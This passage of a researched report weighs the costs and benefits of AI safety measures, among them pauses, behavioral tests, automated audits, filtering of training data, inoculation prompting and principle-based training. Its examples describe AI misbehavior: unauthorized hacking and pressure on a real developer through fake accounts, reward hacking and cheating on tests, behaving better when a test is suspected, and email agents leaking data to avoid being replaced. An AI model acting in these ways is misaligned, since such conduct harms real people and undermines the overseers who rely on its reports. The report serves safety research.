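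OpenAI therefore acted before it had proof, an approach that is more likely to catch a dangerous model but also produces more false alarms. This alarm turned out to be real, and by September 1 further tests had convinced the company that Astra was Critical, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In one test, the model found and used two previously unknown security flaws.

The pause covered only part of OpenAI's work. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Smaller training runs, tests and work on customer products continued. Engineers isolated the programs that run code written by models, cut risky work off from the internet and removed shared services that an agent might exploit. They also attacked their own systems to find gaps, and expanded monitoring, which adds about 20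 percent to the compute used by the work it covers. Safety and alignment work had priority in moving to the secured systems, so a pause need not delay safety research for as long as it delays other work.

While the large run was paused, OpenAI planned to use small runs to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. It restarted the large run on August 28, after putting its new safety and security requirements in place, but still held back some smaller experiments. Its announcements don't give a pass mark, so outsiders can't tell whether the evidence met a standard set in advance or just satisfied the people in charge.

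One of the new tests recreated the circumstances of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the same cybersecurity evaluation and checked whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead. With the usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. That is a large improvement on a known failure, but weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet. In September, OpenAI had to stop again for 11 days after an agent connected to an outside service without authorization.

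It's unclear how much the gate contributed to OpenAI's decision to pause. This was the first time the company had paused AI development for safety reasons, and the framework had committed it to do so (Forlini). But OpenAI had also just suffered a very public failure, and a test result alone might have led to a shorter pause or none. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack specifically, although it listed the attack first among the reasons for urgency in its own announcement.

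Two weeks is about 4 percent of a year, and OpenAI probably lost less than that share of a year's progress because so much other work continued. Customers bore part of the burden later. Astra met the conditions for release partly because OpenAI added safeguards that stop suspicious activity, and the company warned that these might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

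### A fixed wait

A developer can also delay using a model that hasn't failed a test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a legal waiting period before a company may use a much stronger model to help build the next one. He recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) treats the shorter wait as a sign of the pressure to keep pace with rivals. Anthropic's staff can still use a new model for safety and security work during the wait (Parekh, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, 2026).

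The company can keep using its previous model for research, so the progress it loses is roughly

days lost = W × (1 − 1/g)

W is the wait in days, and g is how fast research goes with the new model compared with the old one.

| Wait | Lost if the new model speeds up research by 10% | Lost if it doubles the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.3 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 5.5 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 8.2 days | 45 days |

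The wait therefore slows research little as long as each model is only slightly more useful for research than the last. It slows research much more when models greatly speed up work on their successors, the situation that worries Amodei, and that is when companies will be most tempted to shorten it. With a 90-day wait, a developer that finished a new frontier model every three months would hardly ever use its newest model for capability research.

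A waiting period delays safe and unsafe models alike, so it reduces risk mainly if someone uses the time to examine the model. Fourteen days is enough to run a set of tests and read the worst results. It is probably too short to trace a subtle fault to its cause and retrain the model, which is a good argument for the longer period.

### Whether gates survive competition

When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web. The following month, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*).

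By the end of November, Anthropic had also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that more than 100 technical staff were moving to alignment, security and safeguards. The postponement was meant mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and was not prompted by a security incident, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would take up half of a three-month lead.

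A less encouraging case is Anthropic's own threshold for AI-accelerated research, which the company said in November it had met, based on what it expected from future models. A few weeks later it announced the 14-day wait, which Amodei describes as an experiment. That is less than a quarter of the shortest period he wants the law to require. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains that Anthropic was "gaslighting" readers of its latest safety report about one of the autonomy risks it assesses.

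OpenAI followed its framework, then began rewriting it as its models approached the thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The new version may well be stricter, since OpenAI wants it to cover training as well as release and now requires stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. But OpenAI confirms in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it will continue to "use and evolve" the Preparedness Framework as its own practices change, so it can still change the standard its own models must meet.

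These cases suggest that companies can keep their gates in a close race when the delay is a few weeks. They are poor evidence about what a company would do if a failed test threatened its whole lead, or about companies that care less about safety than these two. Such a company could keep its gate but give the testers too little time. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies this weakness in a proposed government test that would let developers release a model after a deadline even if the evaluators had not finished.

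### Models that suspect a test

A behavioral test is useful only if the model acts in the test as it would elsewhere. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96 percent of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

In its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal numbers to check whether the model acted on the possibility that it was being tested, rather than only considering it. In 43 percent of the transcripts, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. However, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's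 behavior, or in which direction.

For a model that hides bad behavior whenever it suspects a test, the detection term becomes

d = d₀ × (1 − s)

where d₀ is the detection rate when the model suspects nothing and s is the share of tests it recognizes. Take the starting example, in which d₀ is 60 percent. If s is 43 percent, d falls to 34 percent and the gate is still well worth having. If s is 96 percent, d falls to 2.4 percent, well below the 7.4 percent at which the gate pays for itself. Both results assume the worst, since a model may suspect a test and behave no differently. But the concern isn't purely theoretical, because AISI found that models sometimes change their behavior depending on whether someone is monitoring them, as 凤凰网 reports.

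Repeating the test helps if the model's suspicions vary at random. With a 2.4 percent chance of detection in each run, 100 runs would catch the model 91 percent of the time. In practice, repetition would help much less, because a scheming model would probably fail to notice a test mainly in dull situations where it had no reason to misbehave. Tests built from real tasks in the agents' logs would be better, since they should be harder to tell from ordinary work.

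A failure is informative even when the model suspects a test. In July, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code.

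In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat such behavior as important evidence of misalignment, regardless of what the model wrote about being in a simulation.

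XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models did better, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this reflects improved training or greater awareness of being tested. A clean result at a gate could likewise reflect either. The incident also shows that tests can do harm, which should be counted in T. AISI has since stopped enabling internet access by default in its cyber tests.

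### Automated audits

In an automated audit, one AI model plays the user and sets up situations that might lead the tested model to misbehave, and a second model scores the transcripts for signs of deception, cheating and other faults. This saves much of the staff time needed to write and mark tests.

The cost of an audit depends mostly on the number and length of its conversations. If the models involved process 200,000 tokens per conversation, at an assumed average price of $10 per million tokens, each conversation costs $2 and an audit of 2,000 costs $4,000. Having people review the 100 worst transcripts for 20 minutes each would take 33 hours, or most of one person's week. Investigating those 100 as thoroughly as METR did after the Hugging Face attack, at about $300 each, would add $30,000.

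Auditing a model every week during training would therefore use about $200,000 of compute a year, a small fraction of even a 0.3 percent budget at a large company. Reading 100 transcripts a week would occupy one of the ten worried employees almost full-time. They might instead read a small random sample each week, in case the scoring model has missed something, and read 100 only when the scores change sharply.

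### Bumpers

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes using cheap, imperfect tests to align the first AIs that can do the work of human experts. The developer audits the model with several different methods at various points in training. If an audit finds a warning sign, the developer looks for the likely cause, rewinds the later stages of training as far as necessary, changes the data or rewards, and trains again. Monitoring after release may catch problems the audits miss.

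Anthropic tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, found reward hacking on coding tasks, and reduced it by adjusting the training. Testing early also limits how much training the developer has to discard. If a fault appears in the second week of an eight-week run, the developer may lose more than six weeks of training by testing only at the end, but perhaps only a week or two by testing weekly.

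The essay argues that half a dozen well-built methods should be enough to detect dangerous misalignment in these early systems. Six tests that each catch 30 percent of misaligned models would together catch 88 percent if their failures were independent, but far fewer if a model that recognized one test usually recognized the others. If each test also wrongly flags 5 percent of sound models, about 26 percent of sound models will fail at least one, so the team needs a cheap way to investigate warnings before it retrains a model.

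Repeated retraining also weakens the tests, because a model can get through either by being aligned or by evading them. Suppose the six tests miss 12 percent of misaligned models and never flag sound ones, and the team retrains until a model passes. If each attempt has a 50 percent chance of producing an aligned model, the chance that the first model to pass is misaligned is

(0.5 × 0.12) / (0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5) ≈ 11%

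If each attempt has only a 10 percent chance of success, the figure rises to 52 percent. The team would then need almost five attempts on average, compared with fewer than two in the first case, so it should trust a pass less when it follows many failures. *Putting up Bumpers* recommends changing plans if a model keeps failing in the same way. It suggests that an excellent set of methods might withstand thousands of rounds, while a set of only two or three methods could fail after a handful of rounds.

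The essay doesn't estimate the cost, but it acknowledges that each round could require discarding much of an expensive training run. A company in a hurry may be tempted to train away the first symptom without looking for its cause, which can quickly produce a model that passes the tests but isn't safe.

### Public tests and smaller penalties

Outside testers such as AISI publish some of their findings, which developers can use for free. Results for a released model come too late to inform the decision to release it, but they can help a company choose which model to trust with sensitive internal work. Managers may also find a published result harder to ignore than an internal memo. However, a model could score well partly because it recognizes that it is being tested, and public tests become less informative if developers train their models on similar scenarios.

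A company that would never postpone a release might still accept a smaller penalty for a failed test. For example, it could bar a model that fails from editing training code for two weeks while people investigate. Suppose this costs $5 million in slower work and, if the model is unsafe, prevents a fifth of the $20 billion in damage. An automated audit costs $50,000 including staff time, catches only 30 percent of unsafe models, and wrongly fails 5 percent of safe ones. Even if the chance that the model is unsafe is only 0.1 percent, the test prevents $1.2 million of expected damage at an expected cost of about $300,000. Most of the danger remains, but the restriction could protect the next model's training without delaying a launch.

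## Changing the model's data, instructions and rewards in training

A release test can reveal that a model misbehaves, but the developer then has to change the model. Developers use training-time methods to try to produce a better model from the start.

The developer pays for such a method once per model. Afterwards, each use of the model takes no extra compute and nobody waits for a check. A monitor is cheaper to start but uses compute every month, so the training-time method eventually becomes cheaper:

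months to break even = one-off cost / monthly cost of the monitor

Suppose pretraining takes 10 million chip-hours and the company's internal agents use 500,000 a month. A monitor with OpenAI's 20 percent overhead would then take 100,000 chip-hours a month, and the cascade described earlier, with its 1.8 percent overhead, would take 9,000.

| Change to training | One-off cost | Break-even against the 20% monitor | Break-even against the 1.8% cascade |
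|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent more text throughout pretraining | 100,000 chip-hours | 1 month | 11 months |
| 0.1 percent more text near the end | 10,000 chip-hours | 3 days | 5 weeks |

A company that replaces its model every four months would therefore spend less on the strict cascade than on adding 1 percent to the pretraining run. But most of the methods below take far less compute than that. Their main drawback is that nobody gets an alert when they fail, whereas a monitor can catch misbehavior whatever its cause.

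### Removing dangerous knowledge

A model can't easily use facts it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing text related to biological weapons from the pretraining data. A simple program first searched every document for terms from a blocklist. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, over 90 percent of the total, passed without further review. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then checked the rest.

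The classifier took 0.83 percent of the compute used to train the 6.9-billion-weight model, and the whole job took a day and a half on 80 chips. The share should be much smaller for a frontier model, because filtering compute depends on the amount of text, while training compute also grows with the number of weights. For a model with 100 times as many weights, the same filter on the same text would take about 0.008 percent of the training compute.

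The filtered models did little better than chance on the harder of two tests of dangerous biology, and their other abilities did not suffer. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing biology by training them on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific papers. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Anthropic has also pretrained models on filtered data, which reduced their harmful knowledge without reducing their other abilities.

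This protection is most valuable against misuse of models whose weights are public. To guard against misalignment, the developer would instead remove text on topics such as how monitors work and how to evade them. O'Brien and colleagues at Geodesic Research and Redwood Research have pretrained models without such text. The models knew much less about subverting safeguards but kept their general knowledge of machine learning.

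An agent with internet access could look up what the developer removed. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models answered biology questions well when given a passage containing the answer. A developer that filters out descriptions of its monitors therefore also has to keep agents from accessing documents that contain those descriptions. The developer can still give these documents to the few closely watched agents that need them for safety research.

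Filtering seems to work less well on a model's inclinations than on its knowledge of facts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a few documents, nearly all of which a filter can remove, while a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on any particular fact. Earlier experiments found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behavior, and a model may need to have seen some bad behavior to recognize and avoid it.

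### Adding stories about well-behaved AIs

The internet contains a lot of fiction and research about AIs that deceive people or seize power. A model trained on this text might learn to predict that an AI assistant will act that way, and then act that way itself. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining four models whose training data differed only in its text about AI.

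For two of the models, the researchers had other AI models write millions of news articles, stories, lecture transcripts and textbook chapters about AIs facing a temptation, such as a chance to avoid being shut down. In one set the AI gives in, and in the other it considers the bad option and rejects it. These documents made up about 1 percent of the training text. The researchers then gave each model thousands of similar situations and asked it to choose between two actions. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any further training.

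| What the model read about AI | Situations covered by the added documents | Situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and it didn't require filtering out 9 percent of the training data. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so scores of 45 and 51 percent may mostly mean that these small models made no firm prediction about what an AI would do.

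The benefit remained after ordinary training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. With a prompt that told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about misbehaving AIs also ended up better than the ordinary model, perhaps because later training can more easily suppress behavior that a model already recognizes.

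Tice and colleagues also tried adding the good examples only at the end, by training the finished ordinary model on another billion tokens, half of them from new documents. This model chose the misaligned action 15 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for the one trained on such documents throughout. The extra tokens added only about 0.2 percent to the 550 billion used in its earlier training. A developer could therefore try the method on an existing model, and repeat it if the first attempt failed, without a new pretraining run.

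The method may make models less useful. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell from 49 percent to between 45 and 47 percent. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the drop may be chance, but a company racing its competitors would want to know how much is real before it agreed to use the method.

### A test on a larger model

Frontier developers mainly need to know whether the benefit survives the long reinforcement learning that modern models go through. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested this on a model the size of o4-mini. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and the later training that turns the network into an assistant. The team used the documents that Tice and colleagues had published, about 340 million tokens of each kind, and then trained the model to reason about mathematics and code. They left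 out safety training so it could not mask the effect of the documents.

On the original two-choice questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. In more realistic conversations, models trained on either set of documents were about as well aligned as the model trained on neither, or better. On one test of concern for human welfare, stories about misbehaving AIs helped more than stories about good ones. When the models worked as agents and could break rules secretly or cheat on impossible coding tasks, the average scores of the three versions did not differ significantly.

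OpenAI suggests that any documents about alignment may make the subject more prominent to the model, however the AI in them behaves. The documents might also make a model better at noticing when it is being tested. Neither explanation involves the model adopting the good AI's values.

The result may depend on the choice of documents, and OpenAI remains interested in other versions of the method. But a small developer should not expect the drop from 45 to 9 percent to carry over to its coding agents. The documents are free and the extra training is cheap, so the method is still worth trying if the developer measures its effect on agents.

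### Asking for the bad behavior during training

Inoculation prompting takes even less compute, because it changes only the instructions that come with the training examples. Suppose a set of coding examples contains solutions that pass the visible test by printing the expected answer and fail on everything else. Ordinary training on these examples teaches the model to cheat. With inoculation, the developer adds an instruction to cheat to each request, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case." When the model is later used without that instruction, it cheats much less than if it had been trained on the same examples without it.

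One explanation is that the line makes the cheating unsurprising. Training changes a model most when it predicted something else. In a simplified case with a single choice, the push on the score of the chosen answer is

push = 1 − p

where p is the probability the model already gave that answer. If the model would cheat 5 percent of the time on an ordinary request, a cheating example pushes with a strength of 0.95. If the added line raises the probability to 80 percent, the push falls to 0.2. The model has less reason to change its general habits, because the instruction already explains the example.

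Two teams developed the method independently in 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained small models on data that taught them to cheat on code, flatter users, write toxic replies or rely on a false pattern in restaurant reviews. In each case, a well-chosen line reduced the bad habit and largely preserved the useful skill. In one experiment, every training example was a cheat, yet with two of the four lines tested, the model wrote more correct solutions than it had before training.

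In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow fault makes a model behave badly in general. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may also start to express hostility to people. When they added the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training data, the general hostility almost disappeared, but the model still wrote insecure code.

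The wording matters a great deal. Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected a model against learning to flatter, while "Respond as if the above solution is correct" did much less. They recommend testing candidate lines on the model before training and choosing the one that brings out the most bad behavior. In the four cases where the test worked, the correlation between how much bad behavior a line brought out and how well it later protected the model ranged from 0.57 to 0.90.

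Such a search is cheap. If a team tried 20 lines on 500 requests each, with 1,000 tokens per answer, the model would produce 10 million tokens, which would cost $100 at $10 per million. One person could probably do the work in a week. But the team has to know which behavior it wants to prevent, so the method can't protect against a fault that nobody has noticed.

### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

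Frontier developers mostly want to prevent reward hacking during reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own cheats. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that Anthropic has used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but that it only partially protects against reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) shows the method at its best. Two models with 7 and 8 billion weights cheated on nearly every arithmetic puzzle while the added line was present, and almost never once it was removed. However, a model that cheats on nearly every attempt gets little practice at the task. The developer has paid for reinforcement learning and got a model that is safer than one that learned to cheat without the line, but perhaps no better at the task. Repairing the faulty grader would fix both the cheating and the lack of practice,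 so inoculation is most useful when the developer knows how its models cheat but hasn't had time to repair every grader.

The line can also be worded as a request or just as permission. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used both, after a long introduction that described several known cheats. The reason given in the request was that reward hacking would help the developers find weaknesses in their training tasks. The study concludes that training a model on synthetic documents beforehand does not give the same protection against emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues' stories about good AIs had also failed to prevent it.

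Part of the apparent protection may not depend on the line's meaning. A model trained with any fixed sentence may learn to connect its new habits with that sentence and drop them when the sentence is missing. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites researchers who attribute some of the effect to this. This can't explain the whole effect, because Wichers and colleagues also tried irrelevant lines, such as an instruction to avoid the programming language C#, and these worked much less well.

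To the extent that this is true, an inoculated model still has the bad habit, and a sentence similar to the training line can trigger it. Tan and colleagues brought back general misalignment with the prompt "You write insecure code", which they had never used in training. Inoculation also made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested more likely to misbehave when asked to. A developer should therefore test an inoculated model with many sentences that resemble the training line, including ones that mean the opposite, since those can trigger the behavior too.

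Newer versions are meant to make the trigger narrower. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the line to only part of the data, so the model also trains on clean examples without it. O'Brien and colleagues invented a token that stands for a misaligned mode, and trained a model with 120 billion weights on documents that describe AIs as misaligned in that mode and aligned outside it. An invented token is less likely than an English sentence to turn up by accident, but related text nearby can still reactivate the behavior.

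### Training on written principles

A developer can use inoculation to tell a model how to interpret bad examples, and can explain good examples by writing down the principles behind them. OpenAI's deliberative alignment method trains a model to reason about written rules before it answers.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) added an earlier step, which trains the model on synthetic documents that discuss the principles and the reasons for them. These documents can change what a model learns from later examples. In one experiment, two models learned from identical conversations to prefer cream cheese to Brie. One had first been trained on documents that attributed such preferences to valuing affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to valuing American things. The first model then preferred cheaper items when asked about art or transport,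 while the second took more patriotic positions on politics and culture.

They then tested models in the role of a company's email agent that discovers it may be replaced and could prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential data. The training conversations were simple exchanges with no tools.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B: harmful actions | Qwen3-32B: harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the principles | 68% | 54% |
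| Examples with written reasoning, as in deliberative alignment | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the principles, then examples | 5% | 7% |

The documents came to only 41 million tokens. Training on them reduced the number of examples the models needed by a factor of 10 to 60, which would save a small team a lot of time if people had to check each example. On the newer model, however, deliberative alignment caught up when there were enough examples. Training on the documents also reduced the need to train directly on written reasoning, a practice that could make the chain of thought less reliable as evidence.

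Models that had learned a list of rules without the reasons for them sometimes twisted a safety rule to justify harm. The older model did this 20 percent of the time with the bare rules, 12 percent when the researchers added more detailed rules, and 2 percent when they used the same space to explain the reasons instead. Writing a few pages of reasons is among the cheapest improvements for a developer that already trains on rules.

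### Better behavior or better guesses about tests

A model may behave well in the email scenario because it has learned the principles, or because it has learned to recognize a test. Researchers published this type of scenario in 2025, so the training data for newer models may include descriptions of it. Principles that discuss shutdown and self-preservation could also make a model more likely to recognize situations that researchers often test.

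A small calculation shows how misleading this could be. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30 percent of cases when it suspects nothing, and 5 percent when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test one time in five, the measured rate is

0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 30% = 25%

If training makes the model suspect that it is being tested in four out of five tests but changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 10 percent. The model still behaves as before in real work, where it doesn't suspect a test.

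Training may reduce misbehavior in tests only by teaching the model to recognize them. A team can partly check for this by sorting the test transcripts by whether the model mentions a test. If misbehavior falls only because the model mentions a test in more transcripts, the training has taught it to recognize tests. If misbehavior also falls among the transcripts that don't mention a test, some of the improvement is probably real. The check misses suspicions that the model doesn't write down.

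### What 164 bad examples can undo

A more basic objection is that the model may lose the principles during the rest of training. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 110 billion weights to assign ships to trade routes in an invented world. They had first trained some of the models on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on the same amount about dispatchers who maximize profit.

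All the models then learned the job from 8,192 examples in which fairness and profit led to the same choice. When the researchers later made the two conflict, the largest model trained on documents about the charter followed it 90 percent of the time. The documents had steered the model toward one of the two motives that could explain the examples, as in Li and colleagues' cheese experiment.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones that clearly favored profit. The model now followed the charter 13 percent of the time. In conversation, it was about as likely as before to recite the rules correctly and to claim that it preferred following them to making money.

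The method also did not reliably fill gaps in the examples. When the examples showed only five of the charter's seven rules, the largest model followed the other two 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a model that had never read the charter. That is a gain, but few people would rely on a safety rule that the model follows about half the time. The gain shrank when the researchers removed demonstrations of those two rules from the documents and left only descriptions.

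Reinforcement learning weakened the effect too. In one version of the experiment, the charter documents raised the share of fair choices by 34 percentage points after training on examples, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Models that wrote out their reasoning sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose profit anyway.

Baines and colleagues used simplified training and an artificial task, and they note that companies may have better private methods. But a 2 percent error rate is low for a developer in a hurry. In the agent tasks Goodfire examined, leading open models cheated in at least half their attempts. If a developer's graders reward even a small part of that cheating, the rewards may outweigh everything the model has read about honesty. The documents seem most useful when the rewards already encourage the intended behavior, so a small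 team should probably spend its first hours on the graders.

### Rewarding good traits directly

If reinforcement learning can erase good principles, a developer might do better to reward those principles during reinforcement learning. OpenAI tried this in June 2026. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) created realistic conversations that put pressure on traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and concern for people's welfare. In some of these conversations, a user wants a scientific conclusion stated more firmly than the evidence allows, and training rewards the model for admitting the uncertainty.

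They mixed a small amount of this material into an ordinary reinforcement learning run. For comparison, they trained a second model from the same starting point with the same compute but without the new conversations. The method therefore needed almost no extra compute, but the new conversations replaced some other training, and someone had to create them and a way to grade them.

The model with the new material did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, which covered deception, reward hacking, harmful advice, medical conversations and other subjects. The evaluations aren't independent, because many of them measure similar things in the same two models. The evidence is therefore weaker than it would be from 53 independent evaluations, where chance alone would produce a result this lopsided less than once in a million tries. The count also doesn't show how large the improvements were.

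More surprisingly, a model trained only on health conversations improved on tests of deception and reward hacking unrelated to health. Work on emergent misalignment had shown that training a model on one narrow fault can make it behave badly in other areas, and this result suggests that good behavior can spread in the same way. A developer that can grade honesty well in only one field might therefore still improve the model's behavior in others.

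The improved model was also harder to push into bad behavior. Prompts that told it to adopt a harmful character lowered its scores less than the comparison model's, while prompts that asked for better health advice still worked. When the researchers trained a model to give bad medical advice, earlier training in good traits limited the damage, particularly outside medicine. But the comparison model in that experiment had received no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might explain some of the difference.

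On present evidence, this is the most promising of the training methods for a small budget. OpenAI tested it in a realistic training run, and it acts at the stage where the other methods tend to lose their effect. An outsider would still find it hard to estimate the cost of copying it, because OpenAI's summary doesn't give the proportion of new material. Its success also depends on the grader, which will reward answers that merely sound humble if it can't distinguish them from honest ones.

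### Letting AI agents do the research

A team of ten can't write the documents, try the instructions and check the results for every fault in every new model, but AI agents could do much of this work. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that retrains a model to correct faults such as flattery and political bias, with very little human help.

The following month, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the open problem of how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. A score of 100 percent would mean the strong model learned as much from the weak supervisor as it would have from correct answers. Jengar (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* that people reached 23 percent in seven days and that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached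 97 percent in five. The agents used about 800 hours and $18,000, or $22.50 an hour.

In August 2026, Anthropic had its agents try to fix ten known alignment failures in small open models, including deception. The best methods the agents found greatly reduced all ten, and still worked on a test the agents hadn't seen, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The models kept their general abilities. Twenty-eight experienced researchers each spent up to eight hours on the same problems and did worse. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap Anthropic had measured, compared with 20 percent for the researchers.

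The contest favored the agents, which could try a method, look at the score and try again many times, while the people had a working day at most. The result still matters to a small team, whose people have no more time than that. Starting the agents on ideas from human researchers did not improve the results. If each of the ten failures took as much agent time as the April study, the whole project would cost $180,000. That is 0.15 percent of the $120 million that the lowest estimate would give ten insiders at a company of Anthropic's size.

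### Choosing what to work on

The agents did well on problems where a program could score each attempt. Much safety research can't be scored this way, so someone has to judge whether an idea is worth trying. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how well models make this judgment. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write research proposals, and asked experienced safety researchers to rate them, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise their ratings. From these ratings they selected 92 pairs of proposals in which one was clearly better.

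The best model, Fable 5, picked the better proposal 60 percent of the time. The estimate for human researchers is 77 percent, based on how often ratings from a different pair of researchers led to the same choice. With only 92 pairs of proposals, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points. A model that guessed at random would score at least 60 percent about 4 percent of the time, and Baig and colleagues tested several models, so luck might explain much of the best result. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both excellent at other agent work, scored close to chance.

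People are not very reliable judges either. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement rose to 68 percent after discussion and without the ratings that researchers felt unsure about. Keeping only pairs with a large difference in score raised it further, to 77 percent, so that figure describes how often experts agree on fairly clear cases. Fable 5 also did better, at 69 percent, when the two proposals answered different questions.

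Suppose a team must choose between two projects, one that would remove 1 unit of risk and one that would remove 3. Choosing at random would remove 2 units on average. Following a judge who is right 60 percent of the time would remove 2.2, and following one who is right 77 percent of the time would remove 2.5. The human judgment is worth having because it takes little time compared with the project. Two colleagues who read the proposals separately and then discuss them for half an hour would copy the step that helped most in the study.

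The ten worried employees could decide which failures matter and how to measure them, and keep some tests hidden from the agents. The agents would do the long search for a remedy. The employees would also need to read a sample of the repaired model's answers, because an agent that sees only a score may find a way to raise it without fixing the fault.

### Whether a better score means better aims

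All these studies measure how a model behaves in tests, but the developer wants to know how it will behave in situations nobody has tested. A model could score better because it now cares about honesty, because it has learned which answers earn a good grade, or because it recognizes the test. Its scores would be the same in all three cases, but its behavior would differ greatly once it had a chance to do something harmful that it expected nobody to notice.

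The shipping experiment shows that this doubt matters in practice. Two models professed equal loyalty to the charter, but one usually abandoned it for profit. Anyone who judged them by conversation would have considered them equally safe. Unlike these two models, a scheming model would also have a motive to profess loyalty.

Tice and colleagues see this as a reason to start alignment in pretraining. A model that already has unwanted goals when later training begins might pretend to accept the new values to keep its own. If pretraining gives it good inclinations, it may have no unwanted goals to protect. They didn't test this idea, and their models were too weak to pretend in this way.

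A developer can reduce the doubt by testing whether the model still behaves well when it has to give up more to do so. Baines and colleagues varied how much more the fair choice cost than the cheapest one. As the price rose, the model that had learned only from ambiguous examples kept choosing fairly, while the one trained with 2 percent profit-seeking examples did so less and less often. A safety team could run a similar test on a coding agent by giving it tasks in which reporting honestly lowers its chance of success, first slightly and then by a lot. A model that stops being honest when the reduction is moderate has probably not learned to value honesty much.

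The agents' ordinary work is even better evidence, because a model is less likely to treat it as a test. A team that already monitors internal use could compare the rate of confirmed misbehavior before and after a change in training. If the true rate fell from 2 to 1 percent, 5,000 sampled tasks from each model would show the difference clearly, while 1,000 from each might not. The comparison is fair only if the monitor works equally well on both models, so the team should also compare how often each model's reasoning mentions the shortcuts it takes.

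## Why a developer may buy the wrong measures

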